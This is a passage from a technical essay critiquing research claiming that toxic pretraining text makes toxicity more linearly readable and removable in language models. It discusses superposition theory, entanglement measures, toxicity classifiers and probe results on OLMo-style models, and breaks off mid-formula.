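# Linear separability and entanglement of toxicity representations in language models

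## Toxicity as a direction inside a language model

A language model predicts the next piece of a text from the pieces before it. To do this, it computes long lists of numbers, from which researchers can often tell whether the text is toxic, meaning rude, disrespectful or hateful. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) claimed that the more toxic text goes into pretraining (the first and longest stage of training, on a very large body of text), the more easily a simple classifier can detect toxicity from these numbers. They argued that this makes it easier for an engineer to remove toxicity from what the model writes.

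This finding conflicts with the long-standing practice of filtering toxic text out of training corpora. Developers filter because models imitate their data, and the evidence for imitation is good. In *RealToxicityPrompts*, Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020) gave GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, harmless sentence openings and had it complete each one 25 times. For 48% of the openings, at least one completion was toxic. Further training on non-toxic web text lowered that share to 23%, while further training on toxic text raised it to 77%. These results suggested that developers should choose pretraining text more carefully. In *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023) found that developers who filter may have to choose between a model that identifies toxicity well and one that generates less of it. Li and colleagues dispute neither result, and their own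 models do write more toxic text as the toxic share of the pretraining data grows. But once engineers apply a detoxifying method, the models with toxic pretraining become less toxic than the clean ones, at least until the toxic share grows too large.

### Activations, and the idea of a direction

A model cuts text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. For each token it keeps a vector, an ordered list of numbers, and revises it layer by layer. Researchers call this vector the residual stream, a view of the model that goes back to *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021). At the start, the vector encodes little more than the token's identity and its position in the text. Each component of each layer then computes something from the current vector and adds the result back to it, as *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring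 and Control* (2025) explains. After the last layer, the model turns the vector into a score for every possible next token.

Attention heads move information between tokens. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) describes each head as taking in the residual streams of the current token and earlier ones, weighting them, and writing the result into the current stream. The vector at the last word of an insult can therefore carry information about the insult's target, mentioned several words earlier. An "activation" is the vector that a model computes at any such place, whether in the residual stream or at the output of one head. Li and colleagues used a model with 24 layers of 16 heads each, 384 heads in all, and a residual stream of 1,024 numbers per token.

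An activation made up of 1,024 numbers is also a point in a 1,024-dimensional space. A feature is a property of the input that the model represents, such as toxicity or the topic of sport, and its feature direction is the vector of length 1 in that space along which the model encodes it. The activation's projection onto that direction measures how far the activation lies along it. This projection is the dot product of the two vectors, calculated by multiplying them entry by entry and adding up the products. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) compares features to sliders that each new input pushes up or down. *Beyond Fixed Directions* (2026) gives a more exact requirement, that the projection should rise steadily as the property becomes more present in the text.

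The idea that models store features this way is called the linear representation hypothesis. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, trace its current popularity to a 2022 statement that neural networks "represent input features as directions in activation space". The observation behind it dates from 2013, when Mikolov and colleagues found that, in a network's word vectors, "king" minus "queen" was close to "man" minus "woman", as if a single direction represented gender. One way to formalize the hypothesis, given in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026), is to write an activation h as the sum h = c₁ + c₂ + … + cₙ, with one vector for each concept present.

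The strong version of the linear representation hypothesis, that every feature is a linear direction, is almost certainly false. Lee and colleagues list counterexamples, including language models that arrange the days of the week in a circle. The weak version, that some features are linear directions, has plenty of support but is nearly impossible to refute, and evidence for one feature in one model does not carry over to another. The result can also depend on how a feature is described. Lee and colleagues cite a model trained on games of Othello, in which linear classifiers for "black stone or white stone" reached only 62–75% accuracy, while classifiers for "my stone or your stone" reached 99%. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) concludes that the hypothesis is actually a family of hypotheses. Whether toxicity is a linear direction therefore has to be tested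 directly. The survey offers some evidence that it is, listing detoxification among the behaviours that researchers have changed by adding a vector to a model's activations.

Park and colleagues split the linear representation hypothesis into three parts: examples of a concept share a subspace, a linear classifier can measure the concept, and adding a vector can change it. Li and colleagues move from the second part to the third when they claim that making toxicity easier to read also makes it easier to remove. Park and colleagues proved that the parts are connected, given a suitable way of measuring angles, but only for the last layer of a model. Li and colleagues worked on attention heads, which are in every layer, so their inference needs experimental support. The hypothesis also doesn't explain when and why linear directions form, as Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025) point out in *On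 Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*. One candidate explanation is exposure, the amount of relevant text in pretraining.

### What the experiments count as toxic

Li and colleagues scored model-generated text with the Perspective API, a free online classifier from Jigsaw, a Google subsidiary. Jigsaw defines a toxic comment as one that is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable enough that readers would probably quit the conversation. The classifier returns a number between 0 and 1, which Li and colleagues report on a scale of 0 to 100. Gehman and colleagues treated the number as a probability and labelled prompts toxic if they scored above 0.5. When they checked the scores by hand, their judgements correlated with the classifier's at 0.83 on human-written web text but only 0.65 on text from GPT-2.

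Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *Bye Bye Perspective API*, reject reading Perspective scores as probabilities. Jigsaw normalised the scores against a dataset that was half toxic and half non-toxic, which no real corpus resembles, so a score reflects the classifier's confidence under an assumed even split. Jigsaw also retrained the classifier without announcing every update. When another team rescored the prompts of Gehman and colleagues with a later version, about 10,000 moved from toxic to non-toxic and 232 moved the other way, which reduced the number labelled toxic by 49%. Absolute toxicity figures from different years are therefore hard to compare, but differences between models that one team scored at one time should be more reliable.

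As of October 2026, Perspective still runs, but Jigsaw stopped taking requests for access in February. Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives 31 December 2026 as the last day. Hartmann and colleagues have released Perspective scores for 5.9 million existing text snippets, but anyone who trains a new model next year cannot use them to score its output on the scale Li and colleagues used.

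People provide the labels for text that goes into a model. In *ToxiGen*, Hartvigsen, Gabriel and colleagues (2022) used GPT-3 to write 274,186 statements about 13 minority groups, about half of them meant to be toxic and half benign. About 98% contain no profanity or slur. One example says a group is talented at sport and entertainment, "but not much else". Because every group appears about equally often in toxic and benign statements, a classifier cannot identify toxicity just by detecting a group's name.

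Human raters judged only 58% to 67% of the statements GPT-3 wrote from toxic prompts to be toxic, depending on the generation method, so the human ratings are more trustworthy labels than the prompts. Crowd workers rated harm from 1 to 5, and Hartvigsen and colleagues counted anything above 3 as toxic. All three raters agreed on 55% of the 792 statements in the evaluation set, so a classifier should not be expected to match these labels perfectly. Another 8,960 statements have human ratings, and Li and colleagues trained their classifiers on a human-annotated set of the same size. In a separate test, which asked the model itself whether a text was toxic, they used a lower threshold and counted any rating above 2.5 as toxic.

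Gehman and colleagues built RealToxicityPrompts to provide prompts for language models to complete. They took 100,000 sentences from web pages, 25,000 from each quarter of the Perspective scale, and cut each in half. The first half, about 12 tokens long, is the prompt. About 22,000 of the prompts are themselves toxic. *Measuring and Mitigating Toxicity in Large Language Models* (2026) contrasts the explicit toxicity of these naturally occurring prompts with the coded language and surface politeness of ToxiGen.

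Li and colleagues drew 3,000 prompts from each dataset and scored the completions with Perspective. ToxiGen consists of implicit hate, which Perspective systematically misses, according to Hartmann and colleagues. A low score on a ToxiGen completion can therefore mean that the model wrote something harmless, or that it wrote something bigoted in polite words. So in the classifier experiments "toxicity" means harm as human raters see it, while in the generation experiments it means whatever Perspective detects.

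### Separability and entanglement

A linear probe is a simple classifier that multiplies each number in an activation x by a weight, adds up the results, and classifies the text as toxic if the sum exceeds a threshold (w · x > c). Researchers choose the weights w and the threshold c to fit labelled examples, then test the probe on texts they held back. The rule defines a flat boundary through activation space, which is a line in two dimensions and a hyperplane in more. Toxic and benign texts are strictly linearly separable if some such boundary leaves all the toxic ones on one side and all the benign ones on the other. Real data is seldom perfectly separable, so researchers use accuracy on the held-out texts to measure how separable it is. That accuracy should be compared with a baseline, because a classifier that always answers "benign" would be right 70% of the time on ToxiGen's evaluation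 set, where only 30% of the statements are toxic.

Entanglement concerns the directions and not the texts. For two vectors of length 1, the dot product equals the cosine of the angle between them: 1 if they point the same way, 0 at right angles, −1 if they are opposite. Li and colleagues define the entanglement of a feature i as its largest absolute cosine with any other feature's direction:

E(i) = max |vᵢ · vⱼ|, taken over all features j other than i.

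They use the absolute value of the cosine because opposite directions are as dependent as identical ones. Replacing one feature with its antonym, for example, changes a cosine of −1 to 1. Feature directions must overlap when a model represents more features than it has dimensions, a condition known as superposition.

These two things are different, as a small example with made-up numbers shows. Suppose activations have just two entries. Toxicity has the direction t = (1, 0), and sport, a benign topic, has the direction s = (0.8, 0.6). Both have length 1, so their cosine is 1 × 0.8 + 0 × 0.6 = 0.8. A toxic text adds one unit of t to the activation, and a text about sport adds two units of s.

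| Text | Activation | Projection onto t = (1, 0) | Projection onto w = (0.6, −0.8) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benign, not sport | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| Benign, sport | (1.6, 1.2) | 1.6 | 0 |
| Toxic, not sport | (1, 0) | 1 | 0.6 |
| Toxic, sport | (2.6, 1.2) | 2.6 | 0.6 |

Projecting onto t does not separate toxic from benign texts, since a harmless text about sport scores 1.6 and a toxic text about something else scores only 1. A probe can instead use the direction w, which is at right angles to s, so sport does not affect the score. Every toxic text then scores 0.6 and every benign one 0, and a threshold of 0.3 separates them without error, even though the cosine between the two features is still 0.8. Taking the probe's weights as the feature direction, one of the definitions Li and colleagues discuss, does not bring the cosine closer to zero. The matching direction for sport, which ignores toxicity,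 is (0, 1), and its cosine with w is −0.8.

The overlap matters when someone edits the activation. If they move the activation for the toxic text about sport back along w until the probe reads 0, it goes from (2.6, 1.2) to (2.24, 1.68), which is 0 units of t and 2.8 units of s. The edit removes the toxicity but also increases the sport component by 40%.

Conversely, toxicity can be barely separable even when there is no entanglement. If t = (1, 0) and s = (0, 1), the directions are at right angles and their cosine is 0. Suppose the activations also contain normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 2. Projections onto t then centre on 1 for toxic texts and 0 for benign ones, but the two groups mostly overlap. With equal numbers of each, the best possible probe is right about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

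If the standard deviation falls to 0.25, the same probe is right 98% of the time, although neither direction has moved. Higher probe accuracy after toxic pretraining could therefore come from a cleaner signal, with the overlap between toxicity and other features unchanged. It could also come from less overlap, because the two properties affect each other. At that lower noise level, a cosine of 0.8 with sport shrinks the gap between the classes from 1 to 0.6 for a probe that reads along w, and its accuracy falls from 98% to 88%. Accuracy alone is not enough to distinguish the two explanations. Li and colleagues computed the cosine measure in a toy model and probe accuracy in their full-size models, so for real toxicity the entanglement half of their claim is inferred from the toy model.

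## Why sparse exposure could leave a feature entangled

Li and colleagues have a reason to expect that a model which has seen little toxic text will entangle toxicity with other features. When feature directions have to overlap, rare features may be affected most, so toxicity in a model trained on filtered text could overlap with unrelated features that are more common. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022), the source of this theory, implies that rare features get less room, but it doesn't clearly imply that they overlap with common ones. Overlap with common features would matter because steering does more damage if it disturbs a feature that the model needs all the time.

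### A network with more features than dimensions

Elhage and colleagues trained networks small enough to inspect completely, on artificial data whose features they had chosen themselves. Each input x is a list of n numbers, one for each feature. Feature i is absent (xᵢ = 0) with probability S, the sparsity, and otherwise has a random strength between 0 and 1. The network compresses this list into a shorter list h of m numbers, then tries to rebuild the original:

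h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

The matrix W has one column for each feature. Column Wᵢ is the vector that feature i contributes to h. Its direction is the feature direction, and its length shows how strongly the network represents the feature. To read feature i back, the network takes the dot product of h with Wᵢ and adds a constant bias bᵢ. ReLU then replaces any negative result with zero.

Training looks for the W and b that minimise the loss

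L = Σ Iᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ)²

summed over all features and inputs. The importance Iᵢ is a weight that says how much an error on feature i matters. In a language model, it would correspond to how much the feature helps to predict the next token.

When Elhage and colleagues had a network represent five features of unequal importance in two dimensions, the outcome depended on sparsity. When the features were dense, the network represented the two most important ones in a dimension each and left out the other three. At 80% sparsity, it represented four features as two pairs of opposite vectors and left out the fifth. At 90%, it represented all five, arranged as a pentagon. So a feature can have its own dimension, share one, or not be represented, and they found that the changes between these outcomes were abrupt.

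Features can share dimensions because few of them are present at once. Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues (2026) illustrate this with colours in *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition*. If red, green and blue lie in a plane at 120 degrees to each other, a dark red (one third of full red) lands on the same point as salmon (full red with two thirds each of green and blue). If inputs never mix more than two of the colours, salmon can't occur, so the point must be dark red. Sharing also requires the ReLU. Without it, Elhage and colleagues' networks never represented more features than they had dimensions, because the errors from overlap always outweighed the gain.

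In *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022) treat this as a problem of allocating limited capacity. A feature's capacity is the fraction of a dimension it gets, from 0 to 1, and the capacities can't add up to more than the number of dimensions. At the optimum, extra capacity would lower the loss at the same rate, λ, for every feature that shares dimensions. A feature gets its own dimension if extra capacity would lower the loss faster than λ even when its capacity is 1, and it gets no capacity if the rate is below λ even when its capacity is 0.

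In Scherlis and colleagues' own toy model, which squares its activations, the rule is exact. Features share if their importance lies between 2λ/(k − 1) and λ, where k is their kurtosis, which is high when a feature is usually absent and occasionally strong. At k = 21, the range runs from λ/10 to λ, and at k = 3 or below no features share. Scherlis and colleagues also note that in the original toy model, features of similar importance were more likely to share with each other.

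### What an overlap costs

How likely a rare feature is to overlap with a common one depends on what the overlap costs. Take two features whose vectors have length 1 and a dot product of c, set the biases to zero, and suppose that c is positive. Whenever feature 1 is present with strength x₁, the network's reading of feature 2 is too high by cx₁. The squared strength of a feature that is present averages 1/3. If p₁ and p₂ are the frequencies (the chance that each feature is present in a given input), the expected cost of the overlap is

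cost = (c²/3) × (p₁I₂ + p₂I₁)

In each product, the frequency belongs to the feature that causes the error, and the importance to the feature that the network misreads.

A negative c causes much less loss. If only one feature is present, the false reading of the other is below zero and the ReLU removes it. An error remains only when both are present. For exactly opposite vectors (c = −1) and features that occur independently, the expected loss is p₁p₂(I₁ + I₂)/6.

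The table shows both losses for features of importance 1, with a common feature present in 7% of inputs and a rare one in 1%.

| Pair | Cost of a positive overlap c | Cost of opposite vectors |
|---|---|---|
| Common and common | 0.047c² | 0.00163 |
| Common and rare | 0.027c² | 0.00023 |
| Rare and rare | 0.007c² | 0.00003 |

For a rare feature, sharing a dimension with a common feature adds four times as much loss as sharing it with another rare one if the overlap is positive, and seven times as much if the vectors are opposite. Other things being equal, rare features should therefore share dimensions with each other. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) makes the same argument, that rare features can lie close to each other because they seldom appear together, whereas a common feature interferes on many inputs and so adds more loss at the same angle.

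A rare feature may have no choice of partner, however. Elhage and colleagues studied the smallest such case, two features in one dimension. They varied the second feature's importance from a tenth of the first's to ten times as much, and varied how often both features occurred. The network can drop one feature or store the two as opposites. Dropping the second costs about p₂I₂/3, so if p₂ is small, opposites are better whenever

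p₁ × (1 + I₁/I₂) < 2

The rare feature's own frequency cancels out because it scales the benefit of representing the feature and the error caused by the overlap by the same factor. With p₁ at 7%, the network should drop the second feature only if it is less than about 1/28 as important as the first. Here, the network doesn't drop the feature just because it is rare, but places it on the same line as a common feature.

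Adding one more feature and one more dimension changes the result. Suppose one feature is common, two are rare, and all three are equally important. The network can give the common feature its own dimension and store the two rare ones in opposite directions along the other, with a loss of 0.00003. Pairing the common feature with a rare one would give a loss of 0.00023.

In a crowded space, some overlaps have to be positive. Suppose a rare feature is stuck at an angle with cosine ρ to a common one whose vector has length 1. The network can still limit the damage by shortening the rare feature's vector, which weakens the interference in both directions but also makes the reading of the rare feature too low. If a is the squared length of that vector, and co-occurrence is rare enough to ignore, the loss is roughly

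(1/3) × [p₂I₂(1 − a)² + aρ²(p₁I₂ + p₂I₁)]

which is smallest at

a = 1 − (ρ²/2) × (p₁/p₂ + I₁/I₂)

or at zero if this comes out negative. For two equally important features, one seven times as common as the other, a = 1 − 4ρ². A cosine of 0.25 leaves the rare feature with a squared length of 0.75. At a cosine of 0.5 it disappears. Had the two been equally common, the same cosine of 0.5 would have left it with 0.75.

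Elhage and colleagues saw something similar when they trained a network to represent five equally important features, each present 5% of the time, in two dimensions. The five feature vectors formed a regular pentagon. When one feature became rarer, the neighbouring vectors moved toward it. When it was about 2.5 times rarer than the others, the best solution no longer represented it and arranged the remaining four vectors as two opposite pairs. When the feature became more common than the others, their vectors moved away from it.

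Rarity alone therefore suggests that a feature will overlap with another rare feature or, failing that, have a short vector or none. A rare feature can overlap strongly with a common one, as the one-dimensional case shows, but this requires something besides rarity, such as a lack of alternatives or a link between the two features in the data.

### How low entanglement can go

Li and colleagues measure entanglement as the largest absolute cosine, which differs from what the toy model's loss penalises. Two features stored as opposite vectors have the maximum entanglement of 1, but storing them that way adds almost nothing to the loss. The stricter measure makes sense for steering, because pushing an activation away from one of two opposite features pushes it towards the other. The measure also ignores length, so a feature that the network barely represents can have exactly the same cosines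 as one that it represents strongly.

The Welch bound gives the least entanglement that is possible in superposition. For N directions in M dimensions, with N larger than M,

max |vᵢ · vⱼ| ≥ √((N − M) / ((N − 1)M))

where the maximum is over all pairs of different features. Three directions in a plane give √(1/4) = 0.5, and the colour triangle meets this limit, since its cosines are all −0.5. Li and colleagues' experiment has 12 features in 4 dimensions, which gives √(8/44) = 0.43. They treat this as the lowest possible average entanglement.

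Twelve directions in 4 dimensions can't reach the bound of 0.43. Ivanitskiy and colleagues explain that a set of vectors meets the bound only if it is an equiangular tight frame, a perfectly even arrangement in which every pair has the same absolute cosine. According to Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, such arrangements exist for real vectors only when N is at most M(M + 1)/2, which is 10 for M = 4. However, 12 directions can come fairly close. The vectors with two entries of ±1/√2 and two zeros, in every order, give 12 directions when opposite vectors are counted once, and no absolute cosine between them is above 0.5.

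Twelve directions picked at random in 4 dimensions have an average entanglement of about 0.84, compared with 0.5 for directions that are well spread. An experiment of this size can therefore produce any value in that range.

### Three chains and twelve sequences

Li and colleagues built an artificial corpus from three cyclic Markov chains to test whether more data makes a feature less entangled. In a Markov chain, each new state depends only on the current one, and a cyclic chain runs through its states in a loop. The three chains share the same four states but follow different transition rules. Each can produce four distinct sequences, and Li and colleagues count each sequence as a feature, for a total of 12.

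Li and colleagues took less data from one chain than from the other two, varying the amount as a percentage of what the others supplied. They trained a small transformer on each mixture ten times, with different random seeds. The transformer had 4 layers and a 4-dimensional residual stream, so the 12 features had to overlap. To find the feature directions, they trained linear probes on the residual stream to recognise each feature together with the last token, then averaged the probe weights over the four possible tokens. They used the features of the other two chains as a control group.

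When the third chain was scarce, its features were more entangled than the control group's. This entanglement fell sharply as Li and colleagues added data and approached the control group's average of around 0.8.

This supports the claim that scarcity raises entanglement, at least in a network this small, but it doesn't show that plentiful data produces a clean direction. At 0.8, a feature lies about 37 degrees from its nearest neighbour, or from that neighbour's opposite, so moving the activation one unit along the feature's direction still moves it 0.8 units along the neighbour's. This is also close to the 0.84 for random directions, although the comparison is rough because probe directions are not random. The added data made the feature about as entangled as the others, which were badly entangled themselves. Elhage and colleagues' pentagon suggests that a feature could gain more space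 by becoming more common than its neighbours, but Li and colleagues tested a chain that was rarer than the others.

Some of the fall in entanglement could instead come from the transformer learning the scarce chain at all. A probe always returns a direction, even for a feature that the network has hardly learned, and that direction may reflect noise or whatever else distinguishes the sequences. Since the entanglement measure ignores length, a feature with a very short vector can look the same as one with a long vector that points in a similar direction to many others. Comparing the transformer's next-token accuracy on the scarce chain with the entanglement values would help to separate the two explanations.

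Li and colleagues plotted the size of each feature's largest cosine with another feature, but not which feature it was with. Four of the twelve features came from the scarce chain. If those four overlapped mainly with each other, as the loss calculation would suggest, their entanglement would rise without any special overlap with features from the common chains.

### From twelve sequences to toxicity

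Li and colleagues compare toxicity to the scarce chain, because C4, the filtered web corpus they use as clean pretraining text, contains little toxic material. They hypothesise that toxicity's direction overlaps with those of unrelated, more common concepts, and that adding toxic text should separate it from them. Elhage and colleagues were more cautious about their own results, and wrote that it was very unclear what would carry over to real networks.

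In the Markov-chain corpus, a feature is a whole sequence, and each sequence comes from one chain, so no two features are ever present together. Toxicity, by contrast, is one property of a text among many, since an insult also has a topic, a grammatical form and a target. Elhage and colleagues found that features that never occur together tend to settle in opposite directions, where their interference is harmless. An opposite pair has an entanglement of 1. The high entanglement of 0.8 in Li and colleagues' control group may partly reflect this, in which case it is weak evidence of how crowded a language model is.

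#### Width

The transformer was also extremely narrow. When N is much larger than M, the Welch bound is close to 1/√M, and random directions have typical cosines of about the same size. This is 0.5 in 4 dimensions but 0.03 in the 1,024-dimensional residual stream of Li and colleagues' full-size models. The attention heads they later steer have fewer dimensions, 64 each if the 16 heads in a layer divide the 1,024 equally, which gives a typical cosine of about 0.13.

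Liu and colleagues found this pattern in four families of open language models, with about 100 million to 70 billion parameters. They treated each token in the vocabulary as a feature, and took its direction to be the vector the model uses to score that token as the next one. The mean squared cosine between these directions shrank roughly in proportion to 1/M. However, an average over all tokens can hide a few large overlaps, and because toxicity is not a token, this result does not directly show how much its direction overlaps with others.

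For those, the uneven frequencies of features matter more. Liu and colleagues trained a version of Elhage and colleagues' toy model on features whose frequencies fell with rank, using a modified optimiser to keep the vectors from shrinking to zero. The features split into two groups. The common ones had vectors slightly longer than 1, with overlaps close to the Welch bound, while the rare ones had vectors slightly shorter than 1 and overlapped more.

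The common group had room for about M²/2 features, which is more than 500,000 for M = 1,024 and 8 for M = 4. Li and colleagues' two well-supplied chains also have 8 features, but this match could be a coincidence, because a formula for wide networks may not hold at a width of 4. Still, the Markov-chain transformer is much more crowded than the full-size models unless they have an enormous number of features, and nobody knows how many they have.

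To explain their results, Liu and colleagues proposed that the rare features are grouped within a small angle, where they can overlap heavily with each other while staying nearly at right angles to the common ones. They didn't prove that this arrangement is the best one, but it agrees with the two-feature calculation. If toxicity is in such a group, it would be highly entangled by Li and colleagues' measure, but steering along it would mostly disturb other rare features and might do little harm to general ability.

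#### Frequency

*Emergent phases of superposition* (Guo, Liu and Gore, 2026) studied how a feature's frequency affects its share of the space, using 10,000 equally important features. In narrow networks, some features had essentially no vector, even when all were equally common. Above a critical width, every feature had one. That width grows roughly as E × log(n/E), where n is the number of features and E is the average number present in an input. For E = 50 and n = 10,000, it is about 265, up to a constant factor. When frequencies differed, the common features got vectors first and the rare ones last.

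Even above the critical width, common features took up a larger share of the dimensions and suffered less interference than rare ones. Guo and colleagues derived that, in wide networks, the sum of a feature's squared cosines with all the others is approximately 1/h, where h is the number of dimensions the feature occupies (less than 1 in superposition).

This gives an estimate of the disadvantage. With 10,000 features in 1,000 dimensions, the average h is 0.1, so the squared cosines add up to about 10 and a typical cosine is 0.03. A rare feature with half the average h would have a typical cosine of about 0.045, still far smaller than the overlaps in the Markov-chain transformer. The estimate applies only when frequencies are moderately uneven, as in the experiment that Guo and colleagues used to examine the vectors, where the most common feature was about six times as frequent as the rarest.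 In a heavily filtered corpus, toxicity could be far rarer than that relative to other features, and Liu and colleagues' squeezed cluster would then be more relevant.

Both studies found that rare features receive more interference, but their results on vector length differ. Above the critical width, Guo and colleagues found that rarer features had slightly longer vectors, whereas Liu and colleagues found shorter ones. Guo and colleagues attribute the extra length to interference, because the network needs a more negative bias to filter it out and a longer vector makes up for what the bias subtracts. The two-feature calculation above had no bias, so its prediction of a shorter vector may not hold for a network that has one. Liu and colleagues' optimiser also pushed all lengths towards 1, which could explain part of the difference.

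The original toy model covered only networks with unlimited data, as *Superposition, Memorization, and Double Descent* (Henighan, Carter and colleagues, 2023) points out. In that case, a feature's frequency affects the result only through the loss. In a real corpus, a rare feature also has few examples, and the model may not have seen enough of them to learn it well. Adding toxic text increases both the frequency and the number of examples, so an improvement could come from either.

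#### Correlated features

The calculation so far assumed that features occur independently, so overlap only caused errors. Overlap can be harmless when features occur together. Suppose two features always occur together at equal strength, and both have the same direction and a squared length of 1/2. The network then reconstructs each feature's strength as half its own plus half the other's, which is exactly right because the two strengths are equal. The cosine is 1, the error is zero, and the squared lengths add up to 1 instead of 2.

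Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, showed that networks learn arrangements of this kind from real text. They took the 10,000 most frequent words in a Wikipedia corpus, excluding function words such as prepositions, and recorded which of them occurred in each chunk of text. They trained the type of network Elhage and colleagues used to compress and rebuild these lists.

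Words that occurred together got similar directions. The months formed a circle, and seasonal words lay near the months in which they are common, so the presence of "December" helped the network reconstruct "Christmas". With 200 dimensions, related words formed clear clusters. With 800, the clusters were weaker, but they returned when Prieto and colleagues added weight decay, a standard training penalty on large weights. Short vectors keep that penalty low, and when features occur together, overlapping vectors can be short and still reconstruct them.

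Elhage and colleagues had earlier studied correlated features, with somewhat different results. In their networks, these features lay at right angles if there was room and side by side if there wasn't. When space was very tight, two correlated features merged into one vector representing their sum. Prieto and colleagues attribute the difference to the data. In the earlier experiments, the features varied in too many independent ways for a few shared directions to capture them, whereas in real text a few broad patterns explain much of how words occur together.

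Toxicity also occurs together with other properties of text, so its overlaps can't depend on frequency alone. *Spectral Superposition* (Ivanov, Oozeer et al., 2026) distinguishes two reasons why features share dimensions. Interference is incidental when unrelated features, such as marine biology and abstract algebra, share dimensions because they rarely appear together. It is structural when the overlap reflects a relationship between the features, as with the days of the week.

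They illustrate the structural kind with five features in three dimensions. Rock, paper and scissors form a triangle in one plane, while heads and tails point in opposite directions along a line perpendicular to that plane. By Elhage and colleagues' measure, rock, paper and scissors each get 2/3 of a dimension, and heads and tails each get 1/2. Moving an activation towards "rock" changes the reading of "paper" but not that of "heads". Ivanov and colleagues proved that in the toy model, once the features use all the available capacity, they divide into groups like these and interfere only within their own group. A single maximum cosine doesn't show which group a feature belongs to, or whether the overlap reflects anything in the data.

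Li and colleagues' hypothesis concerns incidental interference, and the theory gives some reason to expect that more exposure would reduce it. Structural overlap should depend instead on which features appear alongside toxicity in the added text. If the extra toxic text comes from a single forum, toxicity becomes more frequent but also more strongly correlated with that forum's topics and slang. Its overlap with an unrelated feature could then shrink while its overlap with the forum's vocabulary grows. Because the entanglement measure includes only the larger of the two overlaps, it could rise or fall.

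## Probing models pretrained with and without toxic text

Li and colleagues took all their toxic text from a single forum, 4chan's "politically incorrect" board, where anonymous users can discuss almost anything. They pretrained language models on C4 mixed with increasing amounts of this text. The Markov-chain experiment had led them to expect that toxicity would become easier to read from the activations. It did, but only by about one percentage point on average, and the experiment doesn't show whether the toxicity of the added text was the cause.

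### Six mixtures, twelve models

The models follow the design of OLMo-1B, an open language model with about a billion parameters. *OLMo* (Groeneveld, Beltagy and colleagues, 2024) released the model with its training data and code so that other researchers could study how the data affect it. Li and colleagues kept the clean text fixed at about 20 billion tokens of C4 and added 4chan posts, from none to a nominal 25% of the corpus in steps of 5%. They trained two models on each of the six mixtures, with different random seeds. They considered 25% far too much for practical use, but included it to make sure the best proportion fell inside the range.

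Every model saw the same amount of C4, so a shortage of clean text can't explain any harm seen in the models trained with toxic text. But those models also trained for longer, with the total rising from 20.1 billion tokens at 0% to 25.7 billion at 25%. The extra 5.6 billion tokens are 22% of the larger total, or 28% of the clean text, so the stated 25% is only approximate.

All twelve training runs were short. The Allen Institute for AI trained its July 2024 version of OLMo-1B on 3.05 trillion tokens, more than 100 times as many. On eight standard tests of common sense and basic science, Li and colleagues' models average 51% or 52% at every dose, compared with 60% for Groeneveld and colleagues' OLMo-1B. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, Li and colleagues' models score between 31% and 33%, compared with 25% for random guessing. The probe results therefore come from weak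 models and may not carry over to stronger ones.

The size of the models is also uncertain, because the architecture Li and colleagues describe matches neither the original OLMo-1B nor the July 2024 version.

| Model | Layers | Residual stream | Heads per layer | Heads in total | Numbers per head |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Description in Li and colleagues | 24 | 1,024 | 16 | 384 | 64 |
| Published OLMo-1B, both versions | 16 | 2,048 | 16 | 256 | 128 |

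*Why Larger Models Learn More* (2026) lists OLMo designs by size, and the one with a width of 1,024 has 16 layers and 371 million parameters. With 24 layers, it would have about 500 million, half of what the name OLMo-1B implies. Either Li and colleagues trained a smaller model than the name suggests, or they misdescribed a larger one. The only difference from the official release that they mention is the training data. The model's size affects how crowded its features are, but makes little difference to the statistics of the probes.

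### One probe for each attention head

To measure how well toxicity could be read from the models' attention heads, Li and colleagues fed 8,960 ToxiGen statements to a model trained on C4 alone and to one trained with 25% 4chan text. They recorded each head's output at the last token of every statement, then randomly split each head's outputs into four fifths for training and one fifth for validation. They trained one linear probe per head to predict whether human raters had found the statement toxic, and measured its accuracy on the 1,792 validation statements.

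The last token is a natural choice because attention in these models only carries information forward, so no earlier token can reflect the whole statement. But a head may respond strongly at an insulting word and output little about it at the full stop. A gain at the last token could therefore mean that the model detects more toxicity, or that it carries what it detects further along the text. *Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity* (2025) describes an alternative, training the toxicity probe on activations averaged over all the tokens that a model generates.

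Average probe accuracy was higher for the model pretrained with toxic text. Li and colleagues give a 95% confidence interval for the difference of 0.67 to 1.18, with p = 0.0002. These must be percentage points, because accuracies written as fractions can't differ by more than 1. At the midpoint, about 0.9 points, a typical probe got about 17 more of the 1,792 statements right. The models can't have memorised the statements, because both training corpora date from 2020 or earlier, before GPT-3 generated the ToxiGen text.

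The toxic-pretrained model also had more heads with unusually high accuracy. Li and colleagues consider this the more important result, because inference-time intervention, the steering method they use later, changes only the most accurate heads. Editing fewer, more accurate heads should do less damage to the model's other abilities.

The models' own yes-or-no verdicts on ToxiGen statements, given after four worked examples, became consistently more accurate as the share of 4chan text in the pretraining data grew. This is the only measure of toxicity recognition that covers all six shares. It is also a harder test than probing, because the model has to use whatever it represents about toxicity to answer correctly.

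### How large the gain is

A probe's accuracy near 75% on 1,792 statements has a standard error of √(0.75 × 0.25 / 1,792), or about 1 point. For one head, the difference between two models has a standard error of about 1.4 points, which is larger than the gain, so the gain shows up only in the average over all 384 heads.

Averaging over heads helps less than their number suggests, because all the probes share the same statements. If the validation set happens to contain many statements that are easy for one of the models, most of that model's heads benefit at once. The standard error of an average over n heads is

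σ × √(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n)

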